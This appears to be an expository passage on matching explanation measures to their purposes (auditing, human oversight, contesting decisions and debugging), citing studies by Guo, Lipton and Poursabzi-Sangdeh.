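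### Choosing a measure for a purpose

An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's postcode, should use altered inputs, because an average over ordinary cases can hide the answer, as it did for the loan adviser. Researchers can also score auditors on models with a known fault. Guo and colleagues tested whether explanations based on a model's internal features helped identify which of two models had learned from toxic comments. Five features raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, while one feature made no difference. A language model acted as the auditor, so the result may not apply to people.

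Oversight means noticing a model's mistakes in time to correct them, so the most relevant measure is how often the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone. Knowing what the model normally does gives an overseer a reason to check unexpected outputs, but this helps only with mistakes that break the model's usual pattern. The model's price for the three-bathroom flat followed exactly from the two weights, so someone who knew the weights had no reason to be surprised by it.

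A person who contests a decision needs to know the reasons in their own case, and a low average entropy does not guarantee that they will. Lipton argues that an explanation for this purpose should make falsifiable claims, and that there should be a way to change the decision if those claims prove false. The natural test is to ask applicants which changes would have led to a different outcome, then run the model on the altered applications. Faithfulness matters more here than brevity or general predictability, because a false reason could lead someone to challenge the wrong thing.

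For debugging, Guo and colleagues propose measuring the model's accuracy on new data after the developer has used the explanation to repair the model. Developers may benefit from details that overwhelm other people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual flats by looking at the model's weights, where they could see at once that it would overprice extra bathrooms. Participants who saw the same weights were less likely to correct that mistake than participants who didn't see them.
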